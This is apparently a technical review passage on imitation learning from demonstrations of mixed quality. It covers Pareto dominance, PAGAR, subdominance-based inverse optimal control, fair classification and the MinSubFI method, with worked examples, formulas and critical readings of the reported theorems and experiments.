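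Finally, the guarantee requires that the demonstration met the demonstrator's own standards. Suppose a pilot wants to touch down at less than 2 metres per second but crashes at 30. An imitator that crashes at 25, and is no worse on any other feature, dominates the demonstration. The step $c(\tilde\xi)<\nu$ in the proof is false here, so dominance doesn't guarantee that the pilot would find the imitator's landing acceptable. This is a realistic worry. Shah and colleagues collected landings from non-expert players whose scores ranged from −419 to 303, with an average of 173, and the players at the bottom of that range were probably not satisfied with their landings. A crash in the data does less harm if the imitator also dominates a landing that the same pilot found acceptable, because the guarantee then follows from that landing.

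The theorem does not cover standards for part of a trajectory. Suppose Ruth also wants rotation below 2 in the second half of the descent, and her demonstration has 7 in the first half and 1 in the second. An imitator with 2 in the first half and 5 in the second has a lower total than hers, 7 against 8, but breaks the new standard. The proof would work if the imitator also dominated her demonstration on the second half, provided the second half covers the same period in both trajectories. Shah and colleagues describe a variant of their training method that compares shorter pieces of trajectories.

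### Acceptability defined by the task

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also aim for acceptable behaviour, but define it by the task rather than the demonstrator. They define a task as an ordering of policies from worse to better, together with a non-empty set $\Pi_{acc}$ of acceptable policies that each rank at least as high as every unacceptable one. They call a reward function task-aligned if every acceptable policy gets a higher expected return under it than every unacceptable policy. A task-aligned reward function may still misorder the acceptable policies.

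PAGAR, short for Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward, uses demonstrations as weak evidence about the task. It keeps a set of candidate reward functions under which the expert does well, rather than inferring a single one under which the expert is optimal. In the simplest version, a reward function is a candidate if at most $k$ policies, counting the expert's own, do at least as well as the expert under it.

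Suppose there are 100 policies, 20 of them acceptable, and $k$ is 10. Suppose also that at least one candidate reward is task-aligned, although nobody knows which. Zhou and Li prove that a policy is acceptable if fewer than 20 policies match or beat it under every candidate. An unacceptable policy can't pass this test, because all 20 acceptable policies do better under the aligned reward. The expert's policy passes, since at most 10 policies match or beat it under any candidate, so an acceptable solution exists.

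The proof assumes that the candidate set contains an aligned reward. Zhou and Li acknowledge that a designer usually can't tell which rewards are aligned, and they propose starting with a small $k$ and adjusting it according to the results. Poor demonstrations make this harder. If at least 30 policies match or beat the expert under every aligned reward, $k$ must be at least 30. That is more than the number of acceptable policies, so the theorem no longer guarantees that any policy will pass the test.

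With too many policies to count, PAGAR minimises the worst-case regret over the candidates, where

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,r)=\max_{\pi'}U_r(\pi')-U_r(\pi)$$

and $U_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. One policy, the protagonist, learns the task. A second, the antagonist, learns to do as well as possible under the current reward, and a search looks for the candidate reward with the largest gap between them. A policy that exploits a flaw in one reward will have a high regret if another candidate lacks the flaw. If all the candidates share it, the method gives no protection.

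For this version, the proof of acceptability adds two conditions. The aligned candidates must closely follow the task's ordering of high-scoring policies, and some policy close to the demonstrations must have low regret under all the candidates. Zhou and Li expect the conditions to hold more easily when a task simply succeeds or fails. In maze tasks of this kind, PAGAR needed fewer practice steps than the standard methods it built on, learning from ten demonstrations and in some tests from one. It also did better than those methods in mazes that differed from the demonstrated one. Adding PAGAR to a method called RECOIL raised the average score on three of four simulated robots and left the fourth unchanged. The robot scores measure return, so they don't show whether any demonstrator would accept the behaviour.

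PAGAR doesn't need a list of features with known directions, but it gives individual demonstrators a weaker guarantee. If the task is just to land, an imitator that alternates between Ruth's and Omar's styles can be acceptable for the task even though each pilot rejects half the landings. However, regret measures how far a policy falls short under a given reward, while Pareto dominance is only a yes-or-no test.

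## Subdominance as a measure of shortfall

Pareto dominance gives a learning system little information. An imitator that narrowly misses a demonstration on one feature fails to dominate it, and so does one that crashes. Subdominance measures how far each falls short of dominating the demonstration. Ziebart and colleagues introduced it to train imitators that outperform people, and Shah and colleagues later connected it to acceptability.

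### The formulas

For a single cost feature $k$, the absolute subdominance of a trajectory $\xi$ against a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ is

$$\mathrm{subdom}^k(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\big[\alpha_k\,(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi))+\beta_k\big]_+,$$

and the relative version is

$$\mathrm{relsubdom}^k(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\Big[\alpha_k\Big(\frac{f_k(\xi)}{f_k(\tilde\xi)}-1\Big)+\beta_k\Big]_+.$$

The brackets $[x]_+$ mean the larger of $x$ and zero. Because negative values become zero, a large lead on one feature can't make up for a shortfall on another.

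Ziebart and colleagues fix $\beta_k$ at 1 and learn the slopes $\alpha_k$ from the data. Absolute subdominance is then zero once the imitator beats the demonstration by a margin of at least $1/\alpha_k$. A slope of 4 on distance requires the imitator to be 0.25 better, and a slope of 0.5 requires it to be 2 better. Each unit by which the imitator falls short of the margin adds $\alpha_k$ to the subdominance, so a steeper slope means a smaller required margin but a larger penalty per unit of shortfall.

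An imitator that only just beats the recorded demonstrations may do worse than new ones, and the margin gives some protection against this. The margin also rules out a trivial solution. If $\beta_k$ were zero, setting every slope to zero would give any behaviour a perfect score. With $\beta_k=1$, a slope of zero incurs a penalty of 1 for every demonstration.

The relative version measures the lead as a proportion. With a slope of 5, the imitator's total must be 20% lower than the demonstration's, whether that total is 10 or 10,000. This matters when some tasks are naturally bigger than others. Ziebart and colleagues compared a long cursor movement with a short one and found that, under the absolute version, demonstrations of the long movement had too much influence on the learned weights.

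To combine the features, one can add them up or take the largest:

$$\mathrm{subdom}^{\Sigma}(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\sum_k \mathrm{subdom}^k(\xi,\tilde\xi),\qquad \mathrm{subdom}^{\max}(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\max_k\,\mathrm{subdom}^k(\xi,\tilde\xi).$$

If an imitator's subdominance is 3 on distance and 2 on rotation, the sum is 5 and the maximum is 3. A small improvement in rotation would not change the maximum.

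### Support demonstrations

Suppose an imitator totals 4 on the first feature and 3 on the second, and there are three demonstrations. All slopes and margins are 1.

| Demonstration | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) | 4 − 6 + 1 = −1, so 0 | 3 − 5 + 1 = −1, so 0 | 0 |
| (5.5, 2) | 4 − 5.5 + 1 = −0.5, so 0 | 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| (9, 9) | 4 − 9 + 1 = −4, so 0 | 3 − 9 + 1 = −5, so 0 | 0 |

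The average subdominance is 2/3. It can never be lower than the share of demonstrations that the imitator fails to dominate, which here is one in three, because any feature on which the imitator is worse than the demonstration contributes more than 1.

Only the second demonstration affects what the imitator should do next. Lowering the second feature from 3 to 2.9 reduces the loss, while a small change in the first feature makes no difference. Ziebart and colleagues call demonstrations like this one support vectors, after the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the hardest examples. A demonstration is a support demonstration on feature $k$ if

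$$f_k(\xi)+\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\;\ge\; f_k(\tilde\xi),$$

which includes a demonstration that the imitator beats by exactly the required margin.

The poor demonstration at (9, 9) has no influence here. If it were much worse, at (90, 90), the loss would be the same. But the average of the demonstrations would move from about (6.8, 5.3) to (33.8, 32.3), and feature matching would target this new average.

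Training also changes the slopes. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) gives a rule for finding the best slope for a fixed imitator. The rule sorts the demonstrations from lowest to highest on the feature and stops at the first one where the running average is at least the imitator's total. The best slope makes the margin reach exactly to that demonstration. The full rule also includes a small penalty on steep slopes. On the second feature, the demonstrations total 2, 5 and 9, with running averages of 2, 3.5 and about 5.3. For an imitator at 3, the search stops at 5, so the margin is 2 and the slope is 0.5. The average loss falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and (6, 5) becomes a support demonstration because it lies exactly on the boundary. The demonstration at (9, 9) still has no influence.

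But if the imitator is worse, at 4.5 on the second feature, the search goes all the way to the worst demonstration, at 9, and the slope is about 0.22. If that demonstration were at 90 instead, the slope would be about 0.012, and improving on that feature would barely reduce the subdominance. Poor demonstrations are therefore ignored only once the imitator is much better than they are.

At a value of 6, the imitator is worse than the average of all three demonstrations, and the best slope is zero. Every demonstration then contributes a subdominance of 1 on this feature whatever the imitator does, so learning stalls. Shah and colleagues recommend starting from a policy that already does reasonably well, or keeping the slopes above zero.

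### What the loss leaves out

Inverse reinforcement learning usually tries to reduce the demonstration's suboptimality, which is how much more it costs than the imitator's behaviour:

$$\mathrm{subopt}_w(\tilde\xi,\xi)=\sum_k w_k\,\big(f_k(\tilde\xi)-f_k(\xi)\big).$$

Ziebart and colleagues relate this to the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences on each feature. If both measures use the slopes as weights, and subdominance uses the sum version with no margin, then

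$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,|f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)|=\mathrm{subopt}_\alpha(\tilde\xi,\xi)+2\,\mathrm{subdom}^{\Sigma}(\xi,\tilde\xi).$$

The imitator at (4, 3) is 2.5 away from the demonstration at (5.5, 2). The demonstration's suboptimality is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the subdominance without a margin is 1, so both sides of the equation equal 2.5. The distance to (9, 9) is 11, all of it suboptimality. A method that minimises distance or suboptimality improves its objective by moving the imitator towards (9, 9), even though this makes the imitator worse on both features. Subdominance counts only the part of the distance that comes from features on which the imitator is worse than the demonstration.

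Subdominance can also be read as a worst case. An opponent chooses a weight between 0 and $\alpha_k$ for each feature to make the imitator look as costly as possible compared with one demonstration. It puts full weight on the features where the imitator is worse and none on the rest. The resulting cost difference equals the subdominance, again with the sum version and no margin. Against (5.5, 2), the opponent ignores the first feature, and the difference is 1. Syed and Schapire's opponent also picks the worst weights, but it compares the imitator with the average demonstration. Subdominance uses a separate opponent for each demonstration, so doing well against the bad ones can't offset a failure against a good one.

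### Learning a cost function

The 2022 method learns the weights of a cost function and then uses the trajectory with the lowest cost. Ziebart and colleagues call it minimally subdominant inverse optimal control, where inverse optimal control is another name for inverse reinforcement learning. With $\xi^*(w)$ as the cheapest trajectory under weights $w$, the objective is

$$\min_{w\ge0}\;\min_{\alpha\ge0}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{subdom}_\alpha\big(\xi^*(w),\tilde\xi_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\alpha\|^2.$$

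The last term penalises steep slopes. When the imitator can dominate every demonstration, this penalty makes it do so by the widest possible margin. The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Find the optimal trajectory for the current weights, using a planner or reinforcement learning.
2. Find the support demonstrations for each feature.
3. For each support demonstration, multiply the slope by $e^{\eta(f_k(\tilde\xi)-f_k(\xi^*)-\lambda\alpha_k)}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
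4. Multiply the feature's cost weight by $e^{\eta\alpha_k}$.

Suppose the optimal trajectory is (4, 3), all slopes and weights are 1, $\eta$ is 0.1 and there is no penalty. The only support demonstration totals 2 on the second feature, so the slope there falls to $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. The second feature's cost weight then rises to about 1.09 while the first's stays at 1, so the choice of the next optimal trajectory will depend more on the second feature. If the trajectory stayed the same, the slope would keep falling until it reached about 0.5. The demonstration at 5 would then become a support demonstration and start pushing the slope back up.

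Step 4 avoids calculating the exact gradient, which can be hard because it depends on how the optimal trajectory moves when the weights change. It instead raises the weight of any feature with a shortfall, so it also works when the optimal trajectory jumps from one option to another.

The method needs cost features with known directions and a known or simulated environment. The derivation assumes that the same actions always have the same result. For environments with chance events, Ziebart and colleagues replace each trajectory's totals with a policy's expected totals. Estimating these expected totals takes several attempts by the same demonstrator, and they leave single attempts to future work.

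Step 1 also takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving a control problem every time the weights change. Shah and colleagues consider this impractical for many realistic tasks. They add that the cost function limits the imitator to behaviour that is optimal for some set of weights. Suppose the only possible trajectories are (1, 9), (6, 6) and (9, 1), and the demonstration is (7, 7). Only (6, 6) dominates the demonstration, but whatever the weights are, one of the other two trajectories has a lower cost than (6, 6), so the method never finds it.

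### Guarantees for new demonstrations

Ziebart and colleagues call an imitator $\gamma$-superhuman if it Pareto-dominates a randomly drawn human demonstration with probability at least $\gamma$. For the maximum version, they prove that an imitator trained on $N$ demonstrations is, on average over possible training sets, $\gamma$-superhuman with

$$\gamma\ge 1-\frac{\text{number of support demonstrations}}{N}.$$

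If 30 of 200 demonstrations are support demonstrations on at least one feature, the imitator should dominate at least 85% of new demonstrations. The sum version gives a separate bound for each feature, using only that feature's support demonstrations.

The proof uses a test that leaves out each demonstration in turn, trains an imitator on the others and checks whether it dominates the one left out. Leaving out a demonstration that is not a support demonstration doesn't change the imitator, which still dominates it. The imitator can therefore fail only on support demonstrations, and in the worst case it fails on all of them. The share of failures in this test is an almost unbiased estimate of the failure rate on new data, provided the demonstrations are independent draws from the same population.

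It is a strong assumption that leaving out an easily beaten demonstration changes nothing. If the loss has several separate low points, removing that demonstration could make a very different policy the best one. Memarrast and colleagues rule this out by requiring that training finds the global minimum and that the achievable feature totals form a convex set, meaning any point between two achievable points is also achievable. They acknowledge that this may be unrealistic for complex models such as neural networks.

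Even these conditions don't seem to be enough. The proof needs the total loss, with the best slopes, to be quasiconvex, which means that the loss between two points is never higher than at the worse of the two. The proof shows this for each feature alone and concludes that it holds for the sum, but the three demonstrations above are a counterexample. With the best slopes and no penalty, an imitator at (1, 20) has a loss of 0 on the first feature and 1 on the second, for a total of 1. An imitator at (20, 1) has the same total. Halfway between them, at (10.5, 10.5), an imitator is worse than every demonstration on both features, and its total loss is 2. The bound is therefore better treated as a guide than as a guarantee, at least for the sum version with learned slopes.

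A second bound uses the average $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ of the subdominance over $N$ demonstrations. If $\tilde\mu<1$, then

$$\gamma\ge 1-\frac1N-\frac{N^2-1}{N^2}\cdot\frac{\tilde\sigma^2}{(1-\tilde\mu)^2}.$$

The imitator can fail to dominate a demonstration only if its subdominance is at least 1, and Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity falls that far above its average. With 200 demonstrations, an average subdominance of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the bound implies that the imitator dominates at least about 85% of demonstrations. The bound requires independent samples. Demonstrations kept out of training easily meet this requirement, but training lowers the subdominance of the demonstrations it uses, so a bound calculated from those can be too optimistic.

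The last theorem concerns Fisher consistency, which means that a learner makes the best possible decision given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Some margin-based methods lack it. In one example, demonstrators choose three actions 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. Maximum margin planning, an older method, can minimise its loss by giving all three the same cost, so it doesn't learn to pick the most common one.

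Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum version of subdominance does better if the learner can replace each feature with any strictly increasing function of it, which preserves the order of the trajectories. The learner can then stretch each feature until every dominated demonstration has a loss of 0 and every other one has a loss of 1, so minimising the average loss means dominating as many demonstrations as possible. The proof assumes that the imitator never exactly ties with a demonstration. It also gives the learner far more freedom than the algorithm above, which only adjusts one slope per feature.

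The sum version has a weaker property, since it maximises the sum of the probabilities of beating a demonstration on each feature. Suppose one policy beats half the demonstrations on distance and the other half on rotation, while another beats the same 45% on both. The first policy scores 1 and the second 0.9, even though the first dominates none of the demonstrations and the second dominates 45% of them.

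Neither version helps when no single trajectory can dominate all the demonstrations. *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, compares whole distributions of behaviour instead. It pairs the imitator's trajectories with the demonstrations so that the imitator can learn several distinct styles.

### The cursor experiment

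Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on moving a computer cursor to a target. Twenty people without motor impairments each did 300 pointing tasks. The targets were circles with a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels, at least 200 pixels from the starting point. The researchers used 200 tasks for training and 100 for testing.

The six cost features were the sums of squared position, velocity and acceleration, each taken both along the line to the target and at right angles to it. Position is measured from the target, so a slow movement has a large position total and a fast one has a large velocity total. The method used the relative, sum version of subdominance. For comparison, the researchers trained maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the same task and used the optimal trajectory for the cost function it learned.

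The new method dominated 78% of the held-out demonstrations, against 50% for maximum entropy. The learned weights help to explain the difference. Every demonstration wobbled sideways to some extent, so a nearly straight path beat them all on the features for sideways movement, and the method gave those features almost no weight. It also gave little weight to acceleration, because trajectories that won on velocity usually won on acceleration too. It concentrated on the trade-off between position and velocity. Maximum entropy was fitted to the variation in all six features, and a few very slow movements strongly affected its weights.

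The researchers then removed the slowest demonstrations of each training task. This improved maximum entropy, especially over the first few removals, but it never got above 72%. Subdominance minimisation slowly got worse, because the researchers were removing support demonstrations that resembled the test data. Maximum entropy did better once they had removed 70% or more. When they also removed the slowest demonstrations from the test data, subdominance minimisation did better at every level of removal.

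The reversal fits the theory, which assumes that training and test demonstrations come from the same population. In practice, an engineer who selects the best demonstrations may make this method worse at dominating ordinary ones. But cleaning worked well for maximum entropy only because completion time is a good measure of quality in this task. No single number would measure the quality of driving as well.

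In another test, the researchers trained each method on one task at a time and compared the result with training on all 200. They scored each method's behaviour with the cost function that the same method had learned from all 200 tasks. Training on a single task made the behaviour 1.03% worse on average for subdominance minimisation and 3.68% worse for maximum entropy. Subdominance minimisation was therefore more stable, but with a different cost function for each method, the test does not show that its behaviour was better.

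The experiment used real people, which the researchers say was rare in work on demonstrations of varying quality. But pointing is a simple task with smooth, predictable movements, and a computed trajectory doesn't shake the way a human hand does. Even the maximum entropy method dominated half the demonstrations. The researchers also didn't ask the participants whether they would have preferred the imitator's movements to their own.

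### Fair classification

Memarrast and colleagues applied subdominance to decisions about groups of people. In general, no set of decisions can satisfy all the common measures of fairness, so designers usually have to choose how much accuracy to give up for each one. Memarrast and colleagues instead tried to beat existing decisions on every measure at once, so that nobody has to agree on the trade-off.

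A demonstration here is a whole set of decisions, and four cost features measure how bad the set is. One is the error rate, and the other three are gaps between groups. The first gap is in how often people get a positive decision. The second is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The third is the largest gap in how often people with the same decision turn out to have the same outcome.

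The researchers used two standard datasets. Adult has 45,222 census records for predicting whether income exceeds $50,000, with groups defined by gender. COMPAS has 6,172 records for predicting reoffending, with groups defined by race. For each dataset, an existing fairness method produced 50 sets of decisions as demonstrations. In a second version, the researchers first corrupted the data by randomly flipping outcomes and group labels, at a noise level of 0.2. They trained a logistic regression model directly on the subdominance, without learning a cost function first.

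The table gives the share of demonstrations that each method beat on all four measures.

| Method | Adult | Adult, noisy | COMPAS | COMPAS, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdominance minimisation | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Optimising three fairness measures together | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Post-processing for equal positive rates | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Post-processing for equal error rates | 0% | 66% | 100% | 88% |
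| Robust log-loss, either constraint | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 96% is probably slightly too high, because Memarrast and colleagues also report that the model beat only 94% of the demonstrations on the gap in positive decisions, and it can't have beaten more than that on all four measures at once. The advantage on Adult is still large.

The result on clean COMPAS data is less impressive, because both post-processing methods also beat every demonstration. The share of demonstrations beaten therefore can't distinguish them from subdominance minimisation, but each did better than it on three of the four measures. For example, post-processing for equal positive rates had an error rate of 34.6%, against 36.7% for subdominance minimisation.

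The learned slopes show how much the model could improve on the demonstrations for each measure. On clean Adult data, the slope was about 63 for the error rate and about 5 for the gap in outcomes among people with the same decision, which correspond to required margins of 1.6 and 20 percentage points. The method that produced the demonstrations had already reduced errors, so the model could improve on their error rate only slightly.

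All the demonstrations came from algorithms, so the experiments don't show how the method would compare with human decision-makers. Memarrast and colleagues also warn that decisions that beat biased ones on every measure may still be unfair. For example, if a lender's decisions have a 40-point gap between two groups, a model with a 30-point gap can dominate them.

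## Training a policy to be acceptable

Ziebart and colleagues used subdominance to learn a cost function, which required solving a control problem every time the cost weights changed. Shah and colleagues' method, Minimally Subdominant Focused Imitation (MinSubFI), uses no cost function. It runs a policy on the task, measures how far each attempt falls short of the demonstrations, and adjusts the policy directly.

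### One round of training

Each round has four steps.

1. Run the current policy to get a batch of attempts.
2. Add up each attempt's cost features, set the slopes, and find the support demonstrations.
3. Compute the attempt's average subdominance over all the demonstrations.
4. Use the negative of that average as the attempt's reward, and update the policy with a policy-gradient method.

A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network, so that actions from well-rewarded attempts become more likely. For an attempt $\xi$ and a set of demonstrations $\tilde\Xi$, the simplest update is

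$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\mathrm{subdom}(\xi,\tilde\Xi)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. In practice, such methods usually compare each reward with an expected one. Suppose there are three demonstrations, with totals of (6, 5), (5.5, 2) and (9, 9) on two features, and that all slopes are 1.

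| Attempt | Average subdominance | Reward | Reward minus batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.67 | −0.67 | +0.44 |
| (4, 2.5) | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.61 |
| (7, 3) | 2.17 | −2.17 | −1.06 |

The update makes the actions in the first two attempts more likely and those in the third less likely. An attempt that beats every demonstration by the margin receives the maximum reward, which is zero.

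The subdominance depends on totals, so it is only known once an attempt is over. To help the learner work out which actions caused it, Shah and colleagues divide it among the individual states. For each feature with support demonstrations, states with a higher cost on that feature get a larger share. If the attempt beats every demonstration on rotation by the margin, rotation adds nothing to any state's share. Shah and colleagues found that assigning the whole subdominance at the end of the attempt worked equally well.

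Training the policy directly also lets MinSubFI find trajectories that the 2022 method missed because no cost weights gave them the lowest cost. One example is (6, 6) when the alternatives are (1, 9) and (9, 1). With the demonstration at (7, 7) and slopes of 1, (6, 6) has a subdominance of 0 and each alternative has a subdominance of 3, so MinSubFI favours (6, 6).

### Snippets, recordings and learned features

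A poor demonstration can contain a good stretch. Suppose a pilot's rotation totals 9 in the first half of a descent and 1 in the second, while the imitator's totals are 4 and 2. With a slope of 1, the imitator beats the demonstration as a whole, by 6 to 10, and the demonstration stops influencing training. But on the second half alone, the subdominance is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. A variant of MinSubFI therefore compares snippets, which are portions of trajectories, and uses the largest shortfall:

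$$\mathrm{subdom}^{\mathrm{snip}}(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\max_{(\xi_{sn},\,\tilde\xi_{sn})}\mathrm{subdom}(\xi_{sn},\tilde\xi_{sn}).$$

The snippets need comparable starting points, but an imitator rarely passes through exactly the same states as a demonstrator. Shah and colleagues therefore start the imitator in a random state from a demonstration and run it for 10% to 25% of the maximum attempt length. One version of the method compares snippets with fixed lengths and alignments, and another chooses the alignment by optimisation. Both versions require a simulator that can start in the middle of an attempt, because a real lander can't easily be put back into a spin at 50 metres.

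The offline variant needs no new attempts at all. It treats each demonstration as if the imitator had produced it and scores it against the whole set. Because the imitator's policy differs from the demonstrators', the method weights each demonstration by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde\xi)}{\tilde\pi(\tilde\xi)},$$

the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under an estimate of the demonstrators' policy, which comes from behavioural cloning. A demonstration that the new policy is twice as likely to produce counts double. These ratios can become extreme in long tasks. If each action is only 5% more likely under the new policy, the ratio after 200 steps is about 17,000. Shah and colleagues implement the variant with a modified form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits the effect of large ratios.

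The offline variant is mainly used to prepare a starting policy for the other variants, since training from scratch may stall. Over five pairs of runs, starting from the offline policy gave higher acceptability than starting from a behavioural clone, with about the same returns.

The last variant learns the cost features. Someone labels demonstrations as acceptable or not acceptable, and a small neural network learns to turn each state into three non-negative features. If demonstration $j$ is preferred to demonstration $i$, training raises

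$$\frac{e^{c_{ij}}}{e^{c_{ij}}+e^{c_{ji}}},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the subdominance of $i$ against $j$. For example, if the worse landing falls short of the better one by 2.5 and the better one falls short of the worse by 0.5, the expression is about 0.88. T-REX also learns from ranked demonstrations, but it reduces quality to a single score. Three features can keep competing aims apart.

The labels require some of the human work that MinSubFI otherwise avoids. Shah and colleagues don't explain how they assigned the labels in the experiments. If they used the true return (the score built into each simulated task), this variant had information that the other MinSubFI variants lacked.

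### The bound on satisfied demonstrations

Shah and colleagues call a policy $\gamma$-satisficing if its trajectories are acceptable to the author of a randomly drawn demonstration with probability at least $\gamma$. They state that a policy trained on $N$ demonstrations is, on average, $\gamma$-satisficing with

$$\gamma=1-\frac1N\,\Big|\bigcup_k \tilde\Xi_{SV_k}\Big|,$$

where $\tilde\Xi_{SV_k}$ is the set of support demonstrations on feature $k$. The union counts a demonstration once if it is a support demonstration on any feature. With 100 demonstrations and 20 support demonstrations on each of two features, the bound is 80% if they are the same 20 and 60% if they don't overlap. Adding features can therefore weaken the guarantee, because each new one is another way for a demonstration to remain unbeaten.

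The proof relies on the same leave-one-out test as the earlier bounds, and it has the same gap when the features' contributions are added. The theorem also requires a policy that minimises the subdominance exactly, and PPO may not find one. It concerns the lowest-cost trajectory associated with a policy, but a trained policy may act at random and produce many different trajectories.

Shah and colleagues say the bound covers acceptability that changes, for instance as people gain skill or get tired. It covers such changes only if training and future demonstrations are independent draws from the same population. A mixture of fresh and tired pilots can satisfy that condition. But if every training demonstration comes from a pilot's first week, the bound does not cover what the same pilot will accept a year later.

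### Acceptability in five simulated tasks

The experiments used five standard tasks. In cartpole, the system keeps a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. In lunar lander, it lands a spacecraft, here with the same terrain and starting push every time. In the other three, it has to move a simulated robot forward: a one-legged hopper, a running half-cheetah and a two-legged walker.

Each task had 100 demonstrations from a policy that PPO had trained to a mediocre level. Their returns varied widely, from 6 to 3,441 on hopper. These demonstrators were not satisficers in Simon's sense, because they had no standard for what was good enough. The main experiments test whether the method can dominate demonstrations of mixed quality. Dominating them implies acceptability only if we imagine a demonstrator who was content with each one.

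The five baselines were behavioural cloning, GAIL, T-REX, a version of T-REX that learned weights for the same cost features MinSubFI used, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Like GAIL, AIRL trains a policy against a discriminator, but it also recovers a reward function.

Shah and colleagues measured acceptability by calculating how often an imitator's trajectory dominated a demonstration, which guarantees acceptance. They divided this by how often one randomly chosen demonstration dominated another, so a score of 1 means the imitator did as well as a typical demonstration.

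| Method | Cartpole | Lunar lander | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.73 |
| T-REX | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| T-REX, given features | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.00 |
| GAIL | 2.24 | 0.00 | 6.40 | 3.99 | 0.00 |
| MinSubFI, offline | 2.62 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 1.93 | 2.15 |
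| MinSubFI, online | 2.64 | 1.03 | 1.63 | 1.93 | 1.44 |
| MinSubFI, fixed snippets | 2.68 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.85 | 1.46 |
| MinSubFI, chosen snippets | 2.59 | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| MinSubFI, learned features | 2.04 | 2.24 | 1.46 | 1.74 | 1.86 |

Shah and colleagues claim much higher rates of guaranteed acceptability than existing methods. The table supports this claim for consistency. Of MinSubFI's 25 entries, 23 are above 1, compared with only 5 of the baselines' entries. On lunar lander, no baseline scores above 0.02. Both versions of T-REX do badly everywhere, and Shah and colleagues attribute this to optimising an estimated cost too narrowly, which improves a few features while others reach unacceptable values.

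But the claim is false if it is about the best rates. Baselines score highest on three of the five tasks (GAIL on hopper and half-cheetah, behavioural cloning on walker). On hopper, GAIL scores almost four times as high as the best MinSubFI variant. Its average over the five tasks (2.5) is also higher than that of any MinSubFI variant (1.6 to 1.9), despite scores of zero on two of them. Someone who could test several methods on a new task might well choose GAIL, but there would be good reason to choose MinSubFI if they had to commit to one method in advance.

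The scores also don't show how often the guarantee applies. Behavioural cloning's score of 8.73 on walker can't represent more than 100% of the demonstrations, so a score of 1 represents at most about 11%, and the best MinSubFI variant, which scored 2.15, dominated at most about 25%. The same calculation gives at most about 25% on hopper and 48% on half-cheetah, assuming that all methods faced the same demonstrations. So on at least three of the tasks, MinSubFI left more than half the demonstrations without a guarantee.

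The comparison also favours MinSubFI, the only method here that trains a policy to dominate the demonstrations. A score of zero doesn't mean that a demonstrator would object. GAIL averaged a return of 256 on lunar lander, against 113 for the demonstrations, and still scored 0.00. Its landings must have been worse than the demonstrations on at least one feature, but a pilot who only wanted to land safely would probably have accepted them.

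### Acceptability against true return

MinSubFI has no access to the true return. The table gives each method's mean return over three training runs, along with the mean return of the demonstrations kept out of training.

| Method | Cartpole | Lunar lander | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 116 | 113 | 858 | 686 | 891 |
| Behavioural cloning | 70 | 164 | 671 | 1,283 | 526 |
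| T-REX | 199 | −171 | 1,335 | 1,017 | 20 |
| T-REX, given features | 199 | 195 | 2,657 | 1,535 | 90 |
| AIRL | 15 | −416 | 11 | 768 | −3 |
| GAIL | 200 | 256 | 601 | 1,595 | 489 |
| MinSubFI, offline | 200 | 268 | 570 | 1,626 | 1,461 |
| MinSubFI, online | 198 | 268 | 1,470 | 1,591 | 1,688 |
| MinSubFI, fixed snippets | 199 | 268 | 1,070 | 1,591 | 1,861 |
| MinSubFI, chosen snippets | 197 | 266 | 849 | 1,576 | 1,446 |
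| MinSubFI, learned features | 200 | −269 | 1,373 | 1,463 | 2,592 |

The online variant of MinSubFI beats the demonstrations' average on all five tasks, which no baseline does. This is arguably stronger evidence for MinSubFI than the acceptability scores, because the policy wasn't trained on the quantity being measured. MinSubFI has a large lead on walker, but GAIL comes close to its best variant or ties with it on cartpole, lunar lander and half-cheetah. On hopper, T-REX with the given features has by far the highest return.

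The two tables often rank the policies differently. That version of T-REX earned the 2,657 on hopper with an acceptability score of zero, whereas GAIL had the top acceptability score there but earned less than the average demonstration. Behavioural cloning did the same as GAIL on walker. Among the MinSubFI variants, the worst mismatch is on lunar lander, where learned features gave the highest acceptability (2.24) but a return of −269. Successful landings earn far more than that, so most of these attempts were probably crashes. Shah and colleagues cite this variant's acceptability scores as some evidence that an imitator can satisfy demonstrators without knowing which features they care about, but the return on lunar lander makes that hard to believe for that task.

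Some mismatch between dominance and return is to be expected, because dominance requires an imitator to be at least as good as the demonstrator on every feature, while a high return may come from doing very well on one. A demonstrator may also care about something the return omits, such as how much the cart moves while the pole stays up. But neither reason would make a crash acceptable to a pilot who wanted to land.

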